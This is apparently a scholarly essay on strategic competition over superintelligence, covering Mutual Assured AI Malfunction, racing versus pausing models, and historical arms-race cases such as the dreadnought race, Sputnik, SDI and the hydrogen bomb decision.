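Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They rely on this threat, rather than on promises, to deter states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

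A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then covertly corrupt training data or make chips fail, openly attack cooling and power systems, and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical because burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the escalation steps clear, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves consumers.

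The proposal is a form of deterrence, but it does not depend on the deterrence model's assumption that the rival is greedy. It predicts sabotage even if the leading state means well, because that state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. It also assumes that states can detect a dangerous project in time, disable it with little effort, and avoid a wider war.

A low cost of sabotage makes the threat credible, but it also makes an actual attack more tempting, even against a project that poses little danger. Under the condition *p* ≤ *c*/*V_B*, B will tolerate only a 1 per cent chance of aggression if stopping the leader costs 1 instead of 10. The arrangement therefore depends on the leader recognising the threat and stopping first.

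Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, raises further problems in a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). RAND published the volume with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Mueller notes that America's AI industry is large and has many duplicate parts, so crippling it by physical attack would take more than a few small strikes. Deliberately making it vulnerable would be hard, partly because private companies own most of it. Nuclear vulnerability may also be unique, since a few warheads can do so much damage. Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is losing, which might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy better ones. And China might not want to attack at all if it expected to copy American advances and put them to better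 use.

In a later article, Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that the article does not address whether a state could earn that trust by demonstrating restraint.

### Would the lead be decisive?

In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines broadly enough to include superintelligence, would let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to destroy the rival's submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The rival could also add decoys or hide weapons in the attacker's own country. Even a perfect missile shield would not make the attacker safe, because the rival could smuggle a bomb past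 it.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons, even though its economy is tiny and its population is about 7 per cent of that of the United States. If he is right, a lead in AI would not bring the prize that an aggressive leader wants or the loss that its rival fears. Nuclear weapons would also make a preventive war extremely damaging. If war meant a loss of 80 and being overrun meant a loss of 100, B would not attack until the chance of aggression passed 80 per cent.

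This argument depends on states keeping nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers. Fearon replies that states would hide and vary their forces in response, although he accepts that this could start costly and dangerous arms races. He allows one exception, an AI that could control people's minds, but thinks this is far-fetched. He expects the more serious dangers to come from individuals and small groups who use AI to make biological weapons or spread distrust.

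Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, correctly or not. A false belief that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead could provoke an attack as easily as a true one. He therefore advises the leading state not to oversell AI's military potential. The American government is poorly placed to follow this advice, since companies seeking investment influence expectations more than it does and have good reasons to raise them. Mueller's hope for peace rests instead on the assumption that leaders considering war will remain reluctant to take large risks knowingly.

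In their paper in Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that the major powers will reach each AI milestone at nearly the same time, and they doubt that any state would be alone in the lead for long. They worry more about distinguishing military from civilian AI, which look so alike that inspectors would have to see valuable secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry markers or use separate hardware.

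### Speed and ambiguity

Two contributors to Kreps and colleagues draw opposite conclusions about the pace of AI progress. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period, and AGI might help leaders foresee how others would interpret their moves.

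Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, fears that the balance of power between states could shift so quickly that a government would think it had only weeks to strike. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and ways of talking to each other. Brundage argues that competing AI companies already cut corners. Some used to hold new models back for many months, whereas outside testing now typically lasts days or weeks.

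The disagreement is about whether speed raises the yearly risk of war by a larger factor than it shortens the risky period. Suppose, for illustration, that an ambiguous period carries a 2 per cent chance of war each year. The total risk is about 26 per cent over fifteen years and about 10 per cent over five. But if the faster pace tripled the yearly risk to 6 per cent, the total over five years would be about 27 per cent.

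Kreps also assumes that governments will be able to estimate their rivals' progress from test results and the scale of their computing. She admits that a state that discloses its progress while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage, and a close race would strengthen the temptation to hide. Powell's problem arises even between states that know everything about each other, so clear evidence that a rival was about to win could itself set off an attack.

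### Is racing in a state's own interest?

Supporters of a race to AGI often describe it as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better to race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this view in *Against racing to AGI* with payoffs to a state of 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. They argue that supporters understate the dangers of a race. Solving the technical problem of AI control would still leave the risks of misuse, preventive war and a gradual loss of human power to AI systems. A race also takes away the time that laws and diplomacy need. Much safety research is useful only if developers can stop when it reveals a problem.

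For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. With this change alone, racing is still the best reply to either choice, since 1 is better than 0 and 4 is better than 3. Their case also relies on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does. If racing makes the rival certain to race, and holding back persuades it to hold back with probability *h*, then racing yields 1 and holding back yields 3*h*. Holding back is therefore better if *h* is above one third, whereas with the old payoff of 2, *h* would have to be above two thirds. They intend their numbers only as rankings, but the example shows that their argument relies on the central claim of the spiral model.

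They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. It might need to be many steps ahead, and a rival could catch up by stealing its models or slow it down by sabotage. They concede that an AI which rapidly improved its successors might open a large enough gap. Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers may need the most advanced systems to learn how to control them, so a slower race might also slow their work. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race for monopoly too, but they expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the halt and nobody could verify that the others had stopped.

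*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert, Dung and colleagues, 2026) models when a pause would serve a state's own interest. Each of two states either races to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win later. Whether pausing is the better choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad a loss of control would be.

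A simplified version for two equal states shows how the last of these matters. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If one races alone and is sure to come first, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*, where *C* is the cost of catastrophe. Pausing is better if *C* is above about 2.3, so catastrophe must be more than twice as bad as winning is good. If the loser still received half the winner's benefit, the threshold would fall to about 0.7. But in this version a state whose rival is already racing does better to race as well, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way, so the two states must trust each other to pause together.

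Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive, because neither side can be sure a sprint would succeed. In their model, clearer information can encourage rivals to race, whereas Kreps expects it to calm them.

The argument for a pause requires both governments to fear a loss of control enough to accept one. Roussel and colleagues cite scientists' open letters and opinion polls as evidence that this fear is growing. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it was safe. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The letters and polls show that many people are worried, but they are weak evidence of what the leaders in Washington and Beijing would accept.

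Governments that fear the same catastrophe may still choose differently. In an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and would rather do so safely, while the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. The laggard may want to overtake only because it fears what the leader would do after winning, not because it thinks the leader is weak or wants to expand. But an observer who saw restraint followed by a rival's build-up might conclude that the deterrence model was right.

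## Past leaps that rivals answered by building

Opened archives let historians read papers that a state's rivals never saw. Such papers exist for four leaps that rivals answered by building: the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the American atomic bomb in 1945, the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, and the missile-defence programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. Historians can use them to check whether officials in the reacting state wrote of fear or of opportunity, what happened when the leading state held back, and whether the rival's programme was already under way. The evidence is thinnest for Stalin's motives in 1945.

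### The dreadnought race

HMS *Dreadnought* was so much larger and more powerful than earlier battleships that navies lost confidence in the ships they already had. Britain had the most of these older ships, so *Dreadnought* also reduced Britain's own lead and gave other countries a chance to catch up. Germany was already trying to do so under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the Imperial Naval Office. Its naval laws of 1898 and 1900 had committed it to building a large battle fleet on a fixed timetable.

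Tirpitz's early papers emphasize opportunity. In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter of 1896, he complained that German politicians overlooked the political value of naval power, which the country would need if it wanted to "go out into the world". *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), a draft memo from his Imperial Naval Office, sounds more defensive. It argues that Germany could not hope to strike at Britain's maritime trade, because Britain had far more ships and overseas bases, and should instead have a fleet so large that the Royal Navy would be afraid to fight it. Such a fleet could protect Germany from attack, but it could also make Britain give way in disputes on the other side of the world.

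Many historians think Germany built its fleet mainly to challenge British sea power. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, writes that secret German documents plainly state this aim, and that historians of Germany argue mainly about the reasons for it. Tirpitz reckoned that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, and that it could neither pay for so many nor find the crews. Ganz, in *Colonial Policy and the Imperial German Navy*, reports that many historians see the fleet as a tool for expansion at Britain's expense, even though they put Tirpitz's domestic motives first. If they are right, Germany was a greedy state before the *Dreadnought* existed, and British reassurance would have done little to slow its shipbuilding.

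Many Germans also feared that the Royal Navy would appear without warning and sink their young fleet in harbour, as it had destroyed the Danish fleet in the Napoleonic Wars. But Germany had largely created this danger by building a battle fleet, since a country without one had little reason to expect such an attack.

The *Dreadnought* changed Germany's naval building timetable. A 1908 law kept the planned number of ships but replaced old ones sooner, which meant building dreadnoughts faster. Tirpitz (1920) wrote in *England and the German Fleet* that the centrist and liberal parties were already competing to champion such a law in the summer of 1907, before his office had decided to ask for one. He was writing after Germany had lost the war and had good reason to spread the responsibility, but his account suggests that party politics, as well as the British leap, contributed to the faster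 building.

Meanwhile, as Seligmann describes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had accepted several years of reduced construction budgets. Britain ordered only two dreadnoughts under its 1908 estimates, just as Germany was speeding up. The sequence fits the deterrence model, in which restraint encourages an ambitious rival. But Britain made the cuts to save money, and Tirpitz may have needed no encouragement, because his plan had long assumed that Britain would reach the limit of its resources.

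The British Admiralty had expected Germany to have no more than 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. In the winter of 1908–09, it learned that German shipyards were collecting materials for ships they were not supposed to begin until April 1909. Officials feared that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by 1912, or even 21, against 18 British ships. Crowds demanded eight new battleships at once, and the cabinet eventually agreed to a large programme. Germany completed 10 by the spring of 1912 and did not reach 21 until after war broke out.

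The intelligence itself was quite good. Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms company Vickers, went to Danzig in February 1909 and asked to see the Schichau shipyard. When the yard refused, he walked out on the ice and saw that work had already started on a battleship whose contract was not due for another month. At the end of March, Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that his office had promised two contracts early. He said this was to get a better price, and that Schichau had started work early to avoid laying off workers. Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, later recalled giving London much the same explanation in August 1908.

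The mistake was to assume that ships begun early would also be finished early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, partly because armour plate usually arrived late. The director of British naval intelligence thought they could do it in 30 to 36. Seligmann thinks the Admiralty assumed the worst case out of prudence. Tirpitz had just done something he had always denied doing, so the Admiralty put little trust in his further assurances, and Fisher wanted "a large margin against lying". The fear was genuine, at least among the admirals. One of them gave the same figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a colleague he had no reason to mislead. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, was known as an opponent of naval spending when he took the post, yet he threatened to resign unless he got the ships.

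A spiral reading explains this episode well. Idle shipyards needed work, and London mistook the result for a secret bid for supremacy. But the spiral reading does not explain why Germany was building a fleet of that size. British firmness worked better than Tirpitz had expected, since Britain kept ahead in numbers and made each new class bigger and more expensive. By August 1914, it had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships. But firmness did not bring an early settlement. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, Britain offered to cancel four of the eight ships it authorised in 1909 if Germany would negotiate an end to the race. No agreement followed, and Britain built all eight.

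Some historians deny that Britain was reacting to Germany at all. They say the Admiralty worried more about French and Russian cruisers attacking British trade, and used public alarm about Germany to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann replies that Japan had destroyed most of the Russian navy by 1905, and that Britain stationed all of its new battleships against Germany in the North Sea. The starting date also matters, because Germany seems to be answering a British leap if the account begins in 1906, but Britain seems to be answering a German challenge if it begins in 1898.

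### Stalin's order after Hiroshima

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a secret order to build a Soviet bomb. The decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee under Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief. The committee was to oversee research, find uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, set up an industry to process it, and produce an atomic bomb. Boris Vannikov gave up his post as minister of munitions to run a new directorate in charge of the work. No other organisation could interfere with its work or ask about it without special permission.

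The Soviet Union already had a small bomb project, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov had led since 1943, while the United States was still an ally. Soviet spies had also been reporting on the American work. Traces of this appear in the decree, which put Kurchatov on the Special Committee and ordered Beria to obtain "more complete" information about atomic bombs. In *Stalin and the bomb*, Holloway (1994) likewise treats Hiroshima as the moment when Stalin pushed an atomic programme forward. The leap therefore explains the scale and urgency of the Soviet effort better than its origin.

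The decree gives no reason for the order. Later accounts attribute to Stalin a remark that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power and that a Soviet bomb would remove a great danger. The remark suggests fear, but historians have it only at second hand. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that extensive Soviet records on the early programme came out only after he had finished his book. More documents may not settle the question of motive, though. A security seeker would want to end an American monopoly because the bomb threatened its safety, and a greedy state would want to do so because the bomb stood in the way of expansion. Either could have given the same order at the same time, so the order is weak evidence of which kind of state Stalin led.

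Hiroshima may also have sped up the Soviet programme by showing that an atomic bomb would work. Until August 1945, Soviet leaders could not be sure of this, and their country, ruined by war, had many other uses for its scientists and steel. This effect would not depend on American intentions, and a government might have reacted in the same way to a successful test by a friendly country. Neither model includes the effect, although almost any technological leap will have some of it, because a rival learns that the technology is possible and roughly how long it took to develop.

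The case offers almost no evidence about restraint. The United States kept making atomic bombs after the war, and its officials seriously debated holding back only later, over the hydrogen bomb. If Jervis is right that no reasonable American effort would have persuaded Stalin to live with the monopoly, a pause would have changed little, but nobody tested that judgment about Stalin.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

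In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States. Six weeks later, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind in long-range missiles, and the supposed shortfall became known as the missile gap.

American intelligence agencies reached a similar conclusion. According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), they estimated in December 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Later estimates were more cautious, but still far too high. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reproduces a study by two CIA analysts that compares the February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

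| Soviet ICBM launchers | Number later found | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Middle of 1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Middle of 1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Middle of 1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. By comparison, the British in 1909 feared that Germany would complete about twice as many dreadnoughts as it did.

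The Soviet missile worked, but it was cumbersome and needed a huge amount of support equipment. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and concentrate on a smaller successor. So the Soviet Union, though ahead, was holding back for engineering reasons just when the United States was most alarmed. The Americans could not see this and sped up. Because they did not know about the Soviet restraint, it could not have encouraged them to build, though a comparison of the two countries' deployments over these years might suggest that it did.

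American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests fairly well using radar and intercepted signals. They had almost no evidence about production or deployment, and they decided they could not treat the lack of evidence of launch sites as evidence that there were none. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's guided missiles branch, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers and many factories, but nobody could find the workers or the factories. By April 1960, a working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The Air Force replied that the search must be missing something, since spy planes had not covered large parts of the Soviet Union.

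The agencies' estimates also tended to suit their budgets. In 1960, working from much the same evidence, the Army and Navy forecast about 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 and the Air Force about 200. The Air Force stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, because it would get much of the money for the American response. Its intelligence chief also held a version of the deterrence model, arguing that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and would not settle for a force that only deterred attack. *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'*, an internal CIA memo, objected that people who worried about the gap credited the Russians with perfection and their own side with none.

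Soviet leaders encouraged the error. In February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and on another occasion he boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the actual number did not matter much: "The important thing was that Americans believed in our power." He was also demanding then that the Western powers change their position in Berlin, and a reputation for strength could help him there.

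Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missiles caused much of the alarm that a real missile force would have. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union and spent more on science and students. John F. Kennedy took up the issue in the 1960 presidential campaign and predicted that the Soviet Union would lead in missiles in the early 1960s. But the United States had put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union. To field an ICBM less than two years after Sputnik, it must have started work before the launch, so Sputnik accelerated an existing programme, as Hiroshima had in the Soviet Union.

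Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel passing secrets to the West, exposed the bluff in 1961. In September, the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers (U.S. State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. If fear of a Soviet lead had been the only reason for the American build-up, one would expect it to have shrunk sharply after the new estimate. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, worried that the planned force was too large and might spur the Soviet Union to build more, according to Weapons and Warfare. The administration settled its ICBM numbers that November, and the build-up continued. By then, the Air Force, its contractors and a president who had campaigned on the missile gap all had reasons to want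 the missiles.

Soviet deployments rose soon afterwards. A later estimate published by the U.S. State Department put the operational force at 105 to 120 launchers in October 1963, with about 220 at all stages of construction at the launch complexes. The Soviet Union had begun developing the new missiles in about 1958, before the United States had deployed any ICBMs, so the program did not begin as the frightened reply to the American build-up that the spiral model would predict. The build-up may still have raised the number of missiles that Soviet leaders ordered.

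The spiral model explains the American fear but makes Khrushchev look too innocent, since he wanted to alarm the Americans and succeeded. His behavior better fits one of the blunders Van Evera describes, in which a leader makes threats in the false belief that the other side will give in. The deterrence model explains why Khrushchev thought a show of strength would work. It is less helpful for understanding the American side, because Washington needed firmness over Berlin far more than it needed extra missiles.

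### Star Wars and the Soviet reply

In March 1983, Reagan called for a defence that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that most accounts of SDI have relied on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* draws instead on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry.

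Soviet leaders saw the plan as a threat from the start. Even a defence that could never stop a full-scale attack might stop the few missiles left after an American first strike, leaving the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. The United States was also modernising its nuclear forces and was about to place new missiles in Europe. Together, these steps looked to Soviet leaders like a coordinated attempt to overturn the nuclear balance.

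This fear had little immediate effect on Soviet weapons plans. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production, held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with the American initiative. A panel led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised that prototypes of weapons based on lasers and similar technologies were unlikely before about 2000.

Defence manufacturers were much more enthusiastic. By the summer of 1985, they had assembled a huge package of their own, which the leadership approved on 15 July. One part, D-20, covered ground-based missile defences, and the other, SK-1000, covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The stated goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multilayered defence, but the decision did not commit anyone to deploying one.

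Most of this supposed response to SDI predated it. The government had first approved the new missile defences for Moscow in 1978, and work on Skif, an orbiting laser weapon, had started in 1976. SK-1000 also included the Mir space station and the Buran space shuttle, probably because their builders thought a link with SDI would protect their funding. Podvig finds that so few of the projects were new that the package probably put no measurable strain on the Soviet economy.

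The Soviet Kontakt weapon was a direct reply to an American anti-satellite missile, not to SDI. In 1983, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its anti-satellite tests. In 1984, the United States twice tested a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet Union approved Kontakt, a very similar weapon, although it did not resume its own tests straight away.

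The Soviet leadership began to look for cheaper answers after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where it offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. The resulting programmes, approved in the summer of 1987, relied mostly on proven technology. Engineers proposed missiles with shorter engine burns, to give a defence less time to hit them. They also proposed rotating the missiles to spread the heat from a laser, adding decoys, and giving one missile several second stages so that it would split into many targets early in its flight. Other projects were meant to attack the American satellites directly.

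The Soviet Union never put most of these ideas into practice, but because of them, its leaders believed they could defeat an American defence if one ever appeared, and so could safely cut their own missiles. Later in 1987, they stopped insisting on limits to SDI and signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The more ambitious projects lost support. Officials cancelled the experiments that looked like weapons tests before a model of Skif was launched in May 1987. A software error kept the model from reaching orbit, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

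Supporters of SDI argue instead that American firmness forced the Soviet Union to make concessions by confronting it with an arms race it could not afford. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas, who was SDI's first chief scientist, says he believes the programme played some part in ending the Cold War. But Podvig found no sign in the papers that Soviet leaders ever considered trading away missiles in exchange for limits on SDI. He thinks they were prepared to wait, and that SDI made agreement harder by helping those in Moscow who wanted to continue the arms race. The United States never accepted limits on SDI, so the change in Soviet policy cannot have been a reward for American restraint on the programme.

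In Podvig's account, fear of SDI led the Soviet Union to improve its missiles, and the two countries would have entered a new round of the arms race if arms control had failed. This fits the spiral model, but the large package of Soviet projects in 1985 owes more to manufacturers who saw a chance to get money for work they already had in hand. Cheap countermeasures then allowed Soviet leaders to stop trying to match the United States. This is close to what one would expect from Jervis's argument about relative costs, since a state that can offset a rival's weapon for much less than the weapon costs has little need to copy it.

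### Cases chosen because a race followed

These four cases are famous because a rival responded. If there were, say, forty comparable leaps in the twentieth century and rivals ignored thirty of them, a historian who studied only the other ten might think that leaps nearly always cause races. The ignored leaps would leave few records, because governments seldom write much about weapons they have decided not to build. The missile gap may be misleading in another way. It is the best-known case of an exaggerated threat, but the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter later found that forecasts of Soviet missile deployments in the 1960s were often too low.

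In the four cases, states also showed very little deliberate restraint that a rival could have recognised. Britain cut its shipbuilding before 1909 to save money. The Soviet Union deployed few of its first ICBMs because they were unwieldy, and it concealed how few it had. Its 1983 halt to anti-satellite tests was public but covered only one kind of weapon. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how rivals would respond to a large, visible pause by a state that was clearly ahead.

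The surviving papers can also mislead. Kataev worked with the arms industry, so his collection is likely to contain more about its lobbying than about private fears in the Politburo. If the best available source were a frightened Soviet general's diary, SDI might look more like the start of a spiral. The British records on 1909 have the opposite bias because they come largely from officials whose job was to look for threats.

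Even complete archives would contain only the decisions governments made. The German fleet might have grown almost as fast without the *Dreadnought*, since the naval laws were already in force and the parties wanted more ships. Stalin would probably have continued Kurchatov's project if the United States had kept its bomb secret, but perhaps with a fraction of the money. Historians can use earlier budgets and schedules to judge how plausible such guesses are, but they cannot observe how Tirpitz would have answered a British offer to stop building in 1906, because Britain never made one.

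## Past cases in which a state held back or considered it

The deterrence model predicts that a rival will exploit restraint, so the best evidence for it would be a case in which a leading state stopped and its rival pushed ahead as a result. During the Cold War, the United States seriously debated holding back from developing the hydrogen bomb, and states did hold back from nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961 and from biological weapons after 1969. The Soviet Union eventually went ahead in all three cases, and advocates of firmness can cite each of them.

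A rival that builds up after a state shows restraint may be exploiting that restraint, but it may also have thought the restraint was a trick or planned to build regardless of what the other side did. The build-up alone therefore does not prove exploitation. Firmness is the remedy for exploitation, whereas a rival that doubts the restraint needs better proof that it is real. If the rival would have built anyway, the restraint neither caused the build-up nor could have prevented it.

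### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel. In the autumn of 1949, nobody knew how to build one. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond with an intensive hydrogen bomb programme. The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

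None of the eight advisers who met in October 1949 supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, although the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide" and hoped that American restraint would set an example. They considered it far from certain that the Russians would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and argued that America's atomic bombs could already inflict comparable reprisals. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They wrote that even without inspectors, the United States could very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

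In the same report, the advisers also asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to produce more bomb material. Soviet officials would therefore have seen the United States give up one weapon while building more of the others, and they might not have found that very reassuring.

McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what happened next in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The five commissioners split three to two against the bomb, and Truman asked Acheson and two other officials to advise him. Acheson could not see why American restraint should lead to Soviet restraint, and Bundy found that Oppenheimer and his ally James Conant never gave solid reasons for expecting it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable and that American abstention would not prevent one.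 On 31 January 1950, the three advisers met Truman for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they all nodded, he said, "We have no choice."

Truman asked what the Soviet Union could do, not what it wanted or how it would respond to a pause. If a state would find a rival's monopoly intolerable whatever the rival's motives, it has little need to decide between the spiral and deterrence models.

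| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | | Government orders work on a hydrogen bomb |
| January 1950 | Truman announces his decision | |
| February 1950 | | Government orders development of two designs |
| November 1952 | First full-scale device, "Mike" (10 megatons) | |
| August 1953 | | Intermediate type of hydrogen bomb (0.4 megatons) |
| March 1954 | "Bravo" test (15 megatons) | |
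| November 1955 | | First true superbomb (megaton range) |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was well under way before Truman decided. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, a small group of theorists had been studying the problem since June 1946. In March 1948, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, gave it a detailed account of American ideas for the bomb. Soviet leaders took this as direct evidence that the United States might be about to make major advances, and in June they ordered research on a bomb of their own. American work was in fact still theoretical and had never had a high priority.

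Truman's announcement seems to have affected the pace of the Soviet work. A conference in June 1949 had recommended how to organise it, but Beria made no new administrative decisions until the day Truman spoke. Within four days, the Special Committee that ran the Soviet nuclear programme was discussing how to speed up the work. The decree that followed on 26 February, described in Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, called for a one-megaton bomb weighing no more than five tons, to be completed in 1954. The timing does not prove that Beria had been waiting for the Americans, since the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 had kept many of the same people busy.

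American tests further encouraged the Soviet program. A month after the Mike test, Beria told his scientists to make every effort to finish their own device. The Bravo test later convinced them that an efficient design for a very large bomb existed. They had already ruled out the alternatives, and within weeks they worked out that they could compress the fusion fuel with radiation from an atomic explosion.

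### Would Stalin have exploited an American pause?

The best-known participant whose account supports the deterrence model is Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident. *"Different Minds" in the Jigsaw Puzzle of H-bomb Story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes his 1989 judgment that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up under any circumstances. He thought they would have interpreted an American halt as either a cunning manoeuvre or a sign of stupidity or weakness. In either case, he thought, they would have avoided the trap and immediately exploited "the stupidity of the enemy".

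Sakharov's judgment includes all three explanations. If Stalin would have built the bomb anyway, American restraint would not have been the cause. If he had suspected a trick, he would have continued out of distrust. He would have been exploiting the halt only if he had taken it for weakness and done something extra in response, such as building faster or making new demands. Sakharov did not say how much of the Soviet programme would have depended on such a misreading.

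Sakharov worked on the weapons programme, but in 1949 he was a young physicist with no part in Stalin's political decisions, and he was looking back after forty years. In *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, the American Institute of Physics quotes him as saying that his position in the 1940s and 1950s was "practically a mirror image" of that of Edward Teller, the American bomb's most persistent advocate. His account of Stalin is still plausible. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that Stalin refused to compromise in the first years after the war because he feared that seeming weak would invite more pressure. He might well have seen an American concession as a sign of weakness too.

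Historians who see a missed chance make two arguments. One is that the United States could safely have held back even if the Soviet Union did not. The physicist Herbert York argued this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). In his worst plausible scenario, the Soviet Union ignored American restraint and tested its superbomb in November 1955, as it actually did. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have prompted the Americans to begin a crash programme. The Mike test came 33 months after Truman's decision, so a programme of the same length would have produced an American superbomb by the spring of 1956, about half a year after the Soviet one. York expected it to take less time because computers had improved. Meanwhile, the United States would have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton model that it tested in 1952.

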